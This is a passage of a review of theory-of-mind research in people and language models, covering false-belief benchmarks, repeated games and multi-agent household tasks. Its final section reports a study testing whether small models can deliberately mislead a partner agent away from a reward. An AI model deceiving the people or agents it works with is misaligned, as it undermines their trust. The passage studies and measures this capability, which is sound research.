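These experiments only partly support the common assumption that people act consistently on their predictions. People's forecasts clearly influence what they do, but a researcher who knows only a player's forecast will often be wrong about her next move. A language model that predicts well but plays badly may therefore still resemble a person, and the fair comparison is with people's rate of best responses in the same game. Unlike the persuasion task MindGames, none of these games tests whether adults can change what someone else believes.

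### Live and recorded partners

Interactionists hold that people understand others in a different way when they interact, so they expect a bigger difference than one of effort or attention. Elizabeth Redcay and Leonhard Schilbach (2019) reviewed the brain research in *Using second-person neuroscience to elucidate the mechanisms of social interaction* and concluded that the brain mechanisms used in interaction differ from those used in observation, and that the "mentalizing network" is important to the difference. This network consists of regions that become more active when people think about mental states. It includes parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear.

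People behave differently around a live person. Kaitlin Laidlaw and colleagues (2011) recorded where people looked while they sat in a waiting room with either a stranger or a video of her. They looked at the stranger far less when she was there in person. Lehmann, Bolis and colleagues (2023), in *An Active-Inference Approach to Second-Person Neuroscience*, add that participants were more inclined to look towards an empty chair than towards the same chair with someone in it. But this difference need not involve understanding the other person. You can stare at someone on a screen without consequences, whereas a live stranger may notice and take it as rude or as an invitation to talk.

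Schilbach and colleagues tracked participants' eyes in a brain scanner and made a virtual character respond immediately to each participant's gaze. Sometimes the participant and the character looked at the same object, and sometimes at different ones. The researchers told participants that another person controlled the character and gave them no reason to think about what that person had in mind. In *On the relationship of online and offline social cognition* (2014), Schilbach reports that parts of the mentalizing network were more active when the two looked at the same object, whoever had looked first. When the participant had looked first and the character had followed, activity also rose in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and it rose more in people who said they had enjoyed looking at things together.

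This experiment compares two kinds of interaction, so it cannot show how interacting differs from observing. To test that difference, Schilbach proposes having one group interact with the character and a second group watch a replay of the character's eye movements from those interactions. Both groups would see the same movements, but only the first could affect them.

Rice and Redcay (2016) held the material constant in another way. Participants in a scanner listened to recordings of short passages that did not mention people or mental states. They believed that a live partner was speaking some of the passages over an audio link and that the rest were recorded. The researchers first located each participant's mentalizing regions with a separate task. These regions were more active when participants thought the speech was live. Regions associated with attention and reward showed no significant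 difference.

Rice and Redcay's result is good evidence that people think more about a speaker they believe to be present, even when nothing in the words requires it, but weaker evidence that they think about her differently. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with the activity of large groups of nerve cells. If a region is more active when people have a live partner, they may be thinking in a new way, or they may be thinking in the usual way more often or with more effort.

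The location of brain activity doesn't settle the matter either, because one region can serve several purposes. The temporoparietal junction, for example, also responds when something unexpected catches a person's attention. Lehmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people either exchanged glances with a partner who could respond or saw the same thing when the partner could not. The live exchange raised activity in the mentalizing network and in regions involved in emotion, bodily states and reward. Any of these increases could reflect the excitement of meeting someone or the work of deciding where to look next. Lehmann and colleagues side with the interactionists on this point, but concede that researchers often cannot say what activity in the mentalizing network means, because few experiments were designed to isolate a particular process.

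Schilbach makes a similar point about his own field, and suggests looking at patterns of brain activity instead of amounts. Researchers could train a computer program to detect from brain scans whether someone is sharing a gaze with a partner, then test it, without retraining, on scans of people judging the mental states of someone in a picture. If it could identify those scans too, the two activities would probably share some processing. If it failed, they might involve different kinds of understanding, or the program might have failed only because moving one's eyes and judging a picture are different tasks. For now, the overlap in location favours the simpler view that both activities use the same kind of understanding. In Rice and Redcay's study, a live partner produced extra activity in the same regions that participants had used to think about mental states in a separate task.

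## Language models as observers of stories

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models consist of a short written story and a question about it. The model is an observer, like a child hearing about Sally and Anne, but the story may have been in its training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the older test items, so its correct answers could come from memorised wording.

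### The dispute over false-belief stories

Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models stories like Sally and Anne's, and others in which a container's label doesn't match its contents. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and some language models have theory of mind, or psychologists need to reconsider what the tests have been measuring in children.

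Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5, which had done best in an early version of Kosinski's study. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag labeled "chocolate" and can't see that it contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". Ullman then changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label.

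| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes him | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket. But when Ullman asked about Mark, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he also thinks the cat is in the basket, even though he moved the cat himself.

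Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score because they suggest that the machine has not learned a general method. He also rejects Kosinski's dilemma, because he thinks a false-belief test can be sound for people even if a machine can pass it without theory of mind, just as an engineer can program a robot to pass the mirror test.

The altered stories, however, may test more than theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story one step at a time. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That inference depends partly on knowledge of transparent materials and partly on knowledge of what people learn by looking. The changes are not easy for people either. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024),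 in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave similar ones to 757 people, who failed half of them. This weakens Ullman's argument, which assumes that anyone with theory of mind would find the changes easy.

In their main study, Strachan and colleagues gave people and three language models five kinds of test, adding new items that the models could not have memorised. The models and nearly all the people got the false-belief stories right. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but worse at recognising a faux pas. In one faux pas story, Lisa tells Jill that the curtains Jill has just bought are horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4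 always answered correctly that she did not know.

Meta's LLaMA2, otherwise the weakest of the three models, did better than people on the original faux pas question. Follow-up tests suggested that it tended to say that characters were unaware, regardless of the story. Its high score was therefore misleading, as was GPT-4's low score.

Direct questions about what a character knows have since become easy for the leading models. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) treats success on simple false-belief stories as no longer sufficient and focuses on harder tests. A test can be harder without a longer story or more characters, because models that correctly identify what a character believes can still fail to predict what she will do.

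### Three questions about Mary

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) presents 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character does not know something that the reader does. Language models wrote the stories, and three human annotators had to approve each one. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model being tested has to infer what the character knows.

In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

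1. *Belief:* Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? No, because she can't see into the can.
2. *Behaviour:* Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay, because she doesn't know that there is anything to report.
3. *Judgement:* Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? Yes, given what she knew.

All three answers depend on Mary not knowing about the mould. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models that Gu and colleagues tested. The last three are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Guessing would score 50%.

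| Model | Belief | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that the character was unaware, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as though she knew. The lowest judgement scores are too far below 50% to result from guessing. Llama-3.1-405B called the character's behaviour unreasonable nine times out of ten, apparently because it judged her by what the reader knew. People answer the three questions more consistently, according to Gu and colleagues.

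The belief scores are less impressive than they look because every character in SimpleToM is unaware of the important fact, so the right answer to the belief question is always "no". A model that tends to call everyone ignorant, as LLaMA2 does, would get full marks. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, may well have had this tendency. It scored 91.8% on belief but only 22.1% on behaviour and 49.3% on judgement. For small models, the gap between belief and behaviour scores may therefore exist partly because the belief question is too easy.

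This explanation is less plausible for the larger models, because they predicted behaviour much better when Gu and colleagues placed the belief question and the model's own answer to it before the behaviour question. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. These models could evidently infer from Mary's ignorance that she would pay for the crisps, but without the reminder they often didn't take her ignorance into account. Keysar's volunteers made a similar mistake when they reached for objects that they had themselves hidden from the director.

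General advice helped less. An instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, and telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score only to 62.8%. In one story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning covered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but not whether the neighbour could know, and it predicted a call to animal control instead of an offer to help carry the box.

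Judgement was harder to correct than behaviour. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2% and Llama-3.1-405B's 25.8%.

### How general the gap is

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) studied three small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's mental state in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but predicted her behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. A solved example from a similar story raised it to 66.0% but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

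Gu and colleagues had tested the same model, which scored 88.1% for belief, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement. Both teams found that the model was much better at recognising beliefs than at predicting behaviour, but the size of the difference probably depends on how researchers word the prompt and score the answers.

Saxena and colleagues define the gap as

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

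where explicit questions ask what a character's mental state is, and applied ones ask what follows from it. On SimpleToM the gap was between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points for their three models. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, it was between −0.8 and 8.5. On DynToM, which follows characters whose mental states change over time, one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did 7.3 points *better* on the applied questions.

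These comparisons differ in what they hold constant. In SimpleToM, both kinds of question concern the same fact about the same story. In OpenToM, the explicit questions are about characters' attitudes and the applied ones are about beliefs that take several steps to work out, so a gap could mean that one topic is harder. DynToM also shows that reminders have limits. When Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the characters' mental states, the best of them still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly, so having each state listed was not enough for the models to work out how one had led to another.

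Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the most capable models. The SimpleToM scores suggest that it did in 2025. Averaging the behaviour and judgement scores gives a gap of 46.3 points for GPT-5, 27.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 23.8 for o1-preview. The gap did not shrink steadily over time, since GPT-5 is about a year newer than o1-preview but has a larger gap. Newer models have since superseded all three, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

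The gap matters for interpreting tests in which models take part, because it appears before a model has to do anything. Suppose a model competes with Sally for the marble. It answers correctly that she doesn't know Anne moved it, but it expects her to run to the box anyway, so it runs there first and shows her where the marble is. This move is bad, but it is the best response to the model's forecast. A researcher who asked only what Sally knew would conclude that the model had understood her and failed to act on its understanding. To find out where it went wrong, the researcher would also have to ask what it expected Sally to do.

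### Checking for a single causal model

A language model might answer questions about many stories correctly by using a separate method for each type of story. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers fit a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour. This causal model did not have to match the one people use.

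In Muchovej and colleagues' first setting, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what was in each container, what Jason thought was in it and which fruit he liked, then asked which container he would open. They tried all 243 combinations and recorded the probability GPT-4o assigned to each answer. They then made three checks.

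*Coherence.* They compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program that weighs Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, and with versions of the program that lacked one or more of these. GPT-4o agreed most with the full program. This was not a demanding test, because "box" is the right answer 85% of the time. Jason should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks that it has something he likes and the box does not. But GPT-4o agreed less with a program that always chose the box than with the full program, so it must have taken more than distance into account.

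*Abstractness.* In a second setting, Jason's counterpart is at a foreign film festival and can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. The films are action, romance or both, and every case has an exact counterpart in the fruit setting. If GPT-4o used the same causal model in both settings, its predictions should have matched closely, but their correlation was only 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer what the character believed or wanted from what he did. Across the two settings, the correlation was 0.78 for its answers about beliefs and 0.18 for its answers about desires.

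*Consistency.* A single causal model should also give compatible answers in both directions. Suppose Jason likes only oranges and thinks there are some in the basket. GPT-4o predicts a 90% chance that he will cross the room if he thinks the box holds only apples, and a 10% chance if he thinks it holds oranges too. If the two beliefs are equally likely to begin with and he does cross the room, then

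P(he thinks the box holds only apples | he crosses) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

GPT-4o should therefore be about 90% sure that he thinks so. In the experiment, its inferences often did not follow from its own predictions in this way. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check, asking GPT-4o to predict the action again from the belief or desire it had inferred. It did not reliably predict the action that the belief or desire was supposed to explain.

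The third check is the most convincing, because it compares GPT-4o only with itself. One objection to the second is that its two settings differ in more than their wording. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a greater inconvenience than walking 50 steps, so someone who understands minds well might predict different choices. Muchovej and colleagues expected near-perfect scores on the second and third checks but did not test whether people achieve them. People may not, since adults in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games also made choices that did not fit their stated forecasts.

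The result is also old, since the researchers tested only a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. They expect other models to perform similarly, but the experiment gives no direct evidence about reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which might check a prediction against an inference before answering.

### Forecasting a conversation

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of real conversations instead of invented stories. In these conversations, a counsellor talks to a client, a helper comforts someone in distress, or one person asks another to give to charity. In the first task, a model reads an excerpt and chooses the best description of one speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge or trust in the other speaker. In the second, it gets a list of these mental states without the conversation and chooses which of four continuations fits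 them.

GPT-5 got 93–95% of the first task right, depending on the type of conversation, but only 15–17% of the second, where guessing would score 25%. Most of the other 13 models also did well on the first and scored near or below chance on the second. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 98–99% on the first and 80–87% on the second.

Scores below chance suggest that something about the wrong options led the models to choose them. GPT-4o had written these options to resemble the real continuation. Human checkers agreed on the right answer often enough for only about half of the items, and Yadav and colleagues kept those. They then gave 20 of the counselling items to two specialists. A professional counsellor got all 20 right, and a co-author of the study got 80%, as did Gemini 3 Pro. An expert can therefore find the answers to these items, but nobody knows how well ordinary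 people would do.

The missing conversation does not fully explain the failures. When Yadav and colleagues restored it for a sample of 100 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 27.9% to 65.0%, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5%. Perhaps the continuations GPT-4o invented follow more directly from the listed mental states than what people actually said. The researchers acknowledge that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain in the options.

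Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to a smaller model, Mistral 24B, after masking references to the answer options. Mistral's score rose from 5.9% to 60%, whereas GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. They conclude that Gemini had a sound method that other models could follow. But the reasoning still described the continuation that Gemini favoured, so Mistral could have picked the option that fitted the description. That would also explain why GPT-5's reasoning helped so little, since it usually favoured a wrong option.

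Yadav and colleagues call the first task a test of literal theory of mind and the second a test of functional theory of mind, terms they take from Riemer and colleagues. In the second task, the model predicts what two other people will say to each other. It has no partner to adapt to and takes no action of its own, so the name "functional" does not fit, and the task belongs with the Sally–Anne task among tests in which an observer predicts. The difference between the two tasks is closer to Gu and colleagues' distinction between explicit and applied questions. DialToM would become a participant test if the model took the counsellor's place, chose its own next remark, and was judged by how the client responded.

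## Language models as players and teammates

A language model becomes a participant when researchers give it a partner and score its moves. Most of these tests use short games repeated over many rounds, or simulated households in which several agents share chores. Researchers can also ask the model what its partner knows or will do next, and compare its answers with its moves.

### Scoring prediction and play

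Riemer and colleagues give each model one score for prediction and another for play. The score for prediction is the *literal loss*:

literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here a₁ to a_T are the partner's actions over T rounds, and â₁ to â_T are the model's predictions of them. The function φ turns actions into whatever the researcher wants predicted, such as single moves or the beliefs behind them, and D measures the distance between φ of the actual actions and φ of the predicted ones. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong guesses, so a model that correctly predicts 97 of 100 moves has a loss of 3%.

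The score for play is regret, the shortfall from the best possible play. Suppose the partner in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock for 100 rounds, and a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Paper wins every time and earns 1 point a round. A player who picks at random earns on average

(1/3)(0) + (1/3)(1) + (1/3)(−1) = 0

Her regret is therefore 1 per round, or 100 over the whole game. Random play is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, meaning that when both players do it, neither can gain by changing strategy if the other doesn't. It is a good defence against someone who would exploit any pattern, but it gives up the chance to beat someone who never changes. In their first trials, Riemer and colleagues found that common open models played roughly at random against a partner who always chose Rock.

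A game tests adaptation only if the right move against one partner is wrong against another. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, playing Paper has a regret (the points lost compared with the best move) of 0 against a partner who always plays Rock, 1 against one who always plays Paper and 2 against one who always plays Scissors. A player who prepared for one of these partners and then met one of the three at random would have an average regret of 1 point a round. In a game where the same move is always best, the average regret of such a player would be 0, and a high score would not be evidence of theory of mind.

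### Good forecasts and bad moves

In the main experiment, the partner repeated one randomly chosen move for 100 rounds. Mixtral, an open model from 2023, predicted 96.7% of these moves. Its regret was 0.542 a round, but would have been 0.050 if it had made the best response to each of its own predictions. The base version of LLaMA-2 70B predicted equally well but played about as badly as random choice, with a regret of 0.971. For comparison, Riemer and colleagues ran a simple "tabular" program that starts without knowing the payoffs and records what each move has earned. Its regret was 0.083.

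The prediction task was very easy, however, because Mixtral only had to continue a pattern. It received a transcript of the earlier rounds and had to complete a sentence about what the other player chose, and every earlier sentence of this kind ended the same way. When the researchers instead put both tasks to it as ordinary questions, it predicted only 59.6% of moves correctly. Its regret was 0.881, and following its predictions would have reduced this only to 0.606. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions were no better than guesses, and it played better than it would have by following them. The wide gap between Mixtral's predictions and its moves therefore depends largely on how the researchers asked for the predictions.

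Riemer and colleagues also removed the need to predict by telling LLaMA-3 70B what its partner was about to do, in rock-paper-scissors and two games from economics. In the Battle of the Sexes, players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player always earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives the regret per round. The columns are not comparable with one another because the payoffs are larger in the second and third games.

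| Player and information | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 with the payoffs and past rounds | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| The same, plus the partner's next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| The same, plus an instruction to maximise its points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| Tabular program, learning from scratch | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

Knowing the partner's next move helped, but LLaMA-3 still did worse than the tabular program. This is a failure to act on information about a partner, not a failure of theory of mind, because a player who knows the other's next move only has to look up which reply scores highest. The moves were called J, F and B, so LLaMA-3 could not rely on having read that paper beats rock. When the researchers also removed the record of past rounds, its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 1.275, which is worse than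 random play. LLaMA-3 evidently had trouble using the payoffs, which would lead to high regret even for a player who understood her opponent perfectly.

Riemer and colleagues found the reverse pattern in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. This time, they used the games' familiar names for the moves. Some partners repeated a single move, and others used strategies like *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's previous move.

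| Game | Partner | Moves predicted | DeepSeek model's regret | Tabular program's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Fixed | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Tit-for-tat | 38.6% | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Fixed | 97.2% | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Tit-for-tat | 94.5% | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Fixed | 83.1% | 0.121 | 0.086 |
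| Prisoner's Dilemma | Tit-for-tat | 88.9% | 4.789 | 0.248 |

In the first row, the model played almost perfectly while getting more than a third of its predictions wrong. This supports Riemer and colleagues' claim that neither score can substitute for the other, but it counts against the more popular conclusion that language models understand others and fail to act on that understanding. Someone who plays Paper nearly every round is playing as if she expects Rock, whatever she says when asked. The model's answers were therefore a poor guide to whatever produced its moves.

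In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player can beat a partner who always plays the same move by repeating whatever won last time. This fails against a partner who copies her previous move. If she wins with Paper, he will play Paper next, so she has to switch to Scissors and then to Rock. The DeepSeek model did little better than chance against this kind of partner.

The regret of 4.789 in the last row is harder to interpret. With the payoffs Riemer and colleagues used, two cooperating players earn 8 points each a round and two defecting players earn 5 each. Against a partner who copied its last move, even a player that always defected would earn only about 3 points a round less than by cooperating, so either the partner or the standard of best play must have been different.

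A model can also score low in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it prefers to defect, even if it understands that its partner hopes to cooperate. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning models consistently cooperated less than other models in similar games, and that groups containing more reasoning models earned less in repeated play.

A model's reasoning can help show where a bad move came from. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model through one round against a tit-for-tat partner. The model's reasoning began with the correct idea that the partner might be copying its moves. Within the first 6% of the reasoning, this had given way to the concern that the partner was trying to punish or exploit it, and the model eventually defected. Because the model lost a correct belief before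 it moved, a researcher who had asked about the partner at the very beginning would have recorded good understanding followed by a bad move. This single round suggests that the timing of a question can create an apparent gap between belief and action.

### Taking turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had earlier found that GPT-4 could not coordinate with a partner who took turns in a ten-round Battle of the Sexes. The partner alternated between the two options, beginning with the one GPT-4 preferred. People often settle on taking turns themselves. With the payoffs that Riemer and colleagues later used, a player earns 10 points when both choose her favourite, 7 when both choose her partner's, and nothing when they choose differently. Against an alternating partner, she averages 8.5 points a round if she takes turns too, but only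 5 if she always chooses her favourite.

GPT-4 could predict what the alternating partner would do, and it coordinated better when Akata and colleagues made it state a prediction before choosing. This is better evidence of unused knowledge than Mixtral's results, because the same model improved without learning anything new about its partner. Asking for a prediction first does not always solve the problem, though. A large gap remained when Riemer and colleagues tried it with open models, and it made little difference to the adults in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment.

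In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who defected once and then always cooperated. It might have failed to notice that the partner had changed, so the researchers explained the partner's strategy in advance. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which earns the most points against someone who will cooperate regardless. When they instead told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round. Its unforgiving play is therefore weak evidence about whether it understood its partner.

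The version Akata and colleagues published in 2025 added games against real people and still reported that models did well in games that reward self-interest and less well in games that need coordination. Some later models coordinate better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which also used a repeated Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the final rounds, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

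A partner who repeats one move, or alternates between two, gives a player very little to understand. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses four games that make different demands. In one, the player predicts how confidently a partner will identify something from a clue. In another, two players try to arrive at the same word. The other two involve bluffing and keeping promises. Its definition of functional theory of mind is also stricter than Riemer and colleagues'. An agent must behave as if it has a model of what others know and want, updates that model from what it observes, and uses it to make decisions. A player who repeats whatever won last time would have low regret against a partner who always plays Rock, but would soon fail to meet this definition.

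### Sharing a house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moved from games to teamwork, with 300 tasks for small teams, mostly of three agents, in a simulated house. A team might have to open the fridge and put a picture frame on a particular cabinet. Each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. In over half of the tasks, it can message only certain teammates. In half of the tasks, agents also have private aims, which compete with the shared goal for their time.

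In one failed run, Agent 0 knew that the picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, which was in a kitchen it could not enter. It spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone where the frame belonged. Agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and told Agent 2 to put the frame there, which Agent 2 did. Agent 0 did not name the right cabinet until the run was almost over.

Such a team could also fail because the frame was out of reach or the instructions made no sense. Juneja and colleagues therefore ran each candidate task with everyone's private information revealed to the whole team, and rejected it if the team still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been impossible even for a fully informed team. The control is valuable, but revealing everything also removes the need to decide what to tell whom. An agent that passes with full information and fails without it may misunderstand its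 teammates, or it may be bad at planning a series of messages.

A team succeeds if the objects, doors and so on end up in the right state. The agents then answer belief probes about the same task, such as whether Agent 2 would say a cabinet is open. In the table, "Acted" is the percentage of tasks completed and "Reported" is the percentage of belief probes passed, both averaged over single runs.

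| Model | Standard: acted | Standard: reported | Hard: acted | Hard: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

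Each model attempted every task three times. On the hard tasks, no model completed any task all three times, and Juneja and colleagues compare this score of 0% with the 45.0% average for belief probes. But 45.0% is an average over single runs, so the headline comparison mixes two standards. If models also had to answer the probes correctly in all three runs, the average would be about 16%. The gap on the hard tasks is large by either standard.

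Juneja and colleagues describe each set as containing 150 tasks, but the models seem to have attempted far fewer. The scores for succeeding in all three runs, or in at least one, go up in steps of 2.5 percentage points, as they would with 40 tasks. The published margins of error also match 120 attempts, or three runs of 40 tasks. A model that could reliably complete 7% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing none out of 40.

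The way the researchers created the hard tasks is a bigger problem. An AI agent wrote new tasks using old ones as examples, and 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed. The process also normally kept a new task only if its target model failed it when information was private. The researchers did not similarly select tasks for wrong answers to the belief probes. This selection would probably make models do better on the probes than on the tasks, even if models in general do not know more than they can act on.

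On the standard set, by contrast, models on average acted about as well as they reported, and both Gemini models acted considerably better than they reported. The examples came from other models' failures, which may have helped the Gemini models, but o3's failures were not used either, and it did much better on the probes. Every model scored higher on the hard set's probes than on the standard set's. The hard set probably has easier probes as well as harder tasks, so part of its gap between acting and reporting is unrelated to how well models use what they know.

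Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge, such as not sharing an important fact or asking a teammate to work in a room it could not enter. In eight of the 40, an agent did a job but never informed the teammate who needed to know. That omission would not by itself fail the task, because only the physical result counts. Still, the run with the picture frame shows a real weakness, since Agent 0 had a fact that its teammates needed and did not share it in time. The belief probes come too late to show whether Agent 0, while busy elsewhere, realised that Agent 1 was guessing.

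### Newer models and supplied beliefs

Newer models do far better in a different household test. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model coordinate two agents who moved objects around a house. The model could read everything that had happened, but each agent knew only what it had seen or heard. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 38 of 40 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 37. The tasks were probably easier than those in EnactToM, since one model could see both agents' histories and nobody had selected tasks that models failed.

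Yin and colleagues also tried three simple scripts on 43 of these tasks. A script that relied on what each agent believed completed 42, one that relied on where things really were completed 13, and one that had the agents explore first completed 39. The agents' beliefs mattered, but a model could also do well by having the agents search the house, without working out what either of them thought. Claude may have done something like this, since it correctly answered only 71.2% of direct questions about the agents' beliefs.

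The most useful part of the study is a control in which the researchers told the model what each agent believed. If a model fails because it cannot work out beliefs, this should solve the problem. It helped Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, complete 30 of 40 tasks instead of 22. It did not help the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Given the beliefs, that model could say where an agent would expect to find an object in 216 of 218 cases, but it completed only one of the 40 tasks. In 35 of them, it never gave either agent a job. It could use a belief to answer a question but not to direct the agents, so it seems to lack management skill more than theory of mind.

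In a second test, a model read about five people arranging meetings, some of whom had heard about changes to the calendar that others had missed. It had to write the best plan each person could propose given what that person knew. The model is an observer in this test, even though it writes plans, because it has no part in the meetings and only works out what others would propose. Claude described the beliefs correctly in all 455 cases but produced the best plan in only 309. Qwen3.5-9B did better on plans than on beliefs, with 227 best plans and 66 correct descriptions.

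Most of this difference comes from the difficulty of scheduling. On a matched set of 335 cases, telling Claude everyone's beliefs in words raised its number of best plans only from 232 to 259. Another 43 of its plans were workable but moved more appointments, or costlier ones, than necessary. A model could also score well without considering beliefs, because in 466 of 485 cases the best plan for the true calendars was also the best plan for the person's mistaken version of them. In the other 19 cases, Gemini got every one right, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each. These 19 cases are better evidence about theory of mind than the other 466, but they are too few to rank the models with any confidence, and Yin and colleagues did not repeat their runs.

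### Guiding and misleading a partner

An agent in these households can do well by telling its teammates the truth. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can also mislead. Two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. Only one agent, the *subject*, knows which box. Depending on the condition, the subject has to guide its partner to the reward or away from it. The subject can use movement, gaze and facial expression in all ten rounds, and it answers a spoken question in three of them. At the end, whichever box the partner has come closest to is opened.

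Yan and colleagues tested 11 models that process both images and text, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Most could not produce movements and glances that pointed consistently towards either box. When a subject did give clear signals, its partner usually failed to act on them, and some partners tended to end up at the same box whatever the subject did. A hybrid system with a purpose-built theory-of-mind module succeeded in every condition. This shows that the task is possible, but the system differs from the other models in too many ways to conclude that they failed because they lack such a module.

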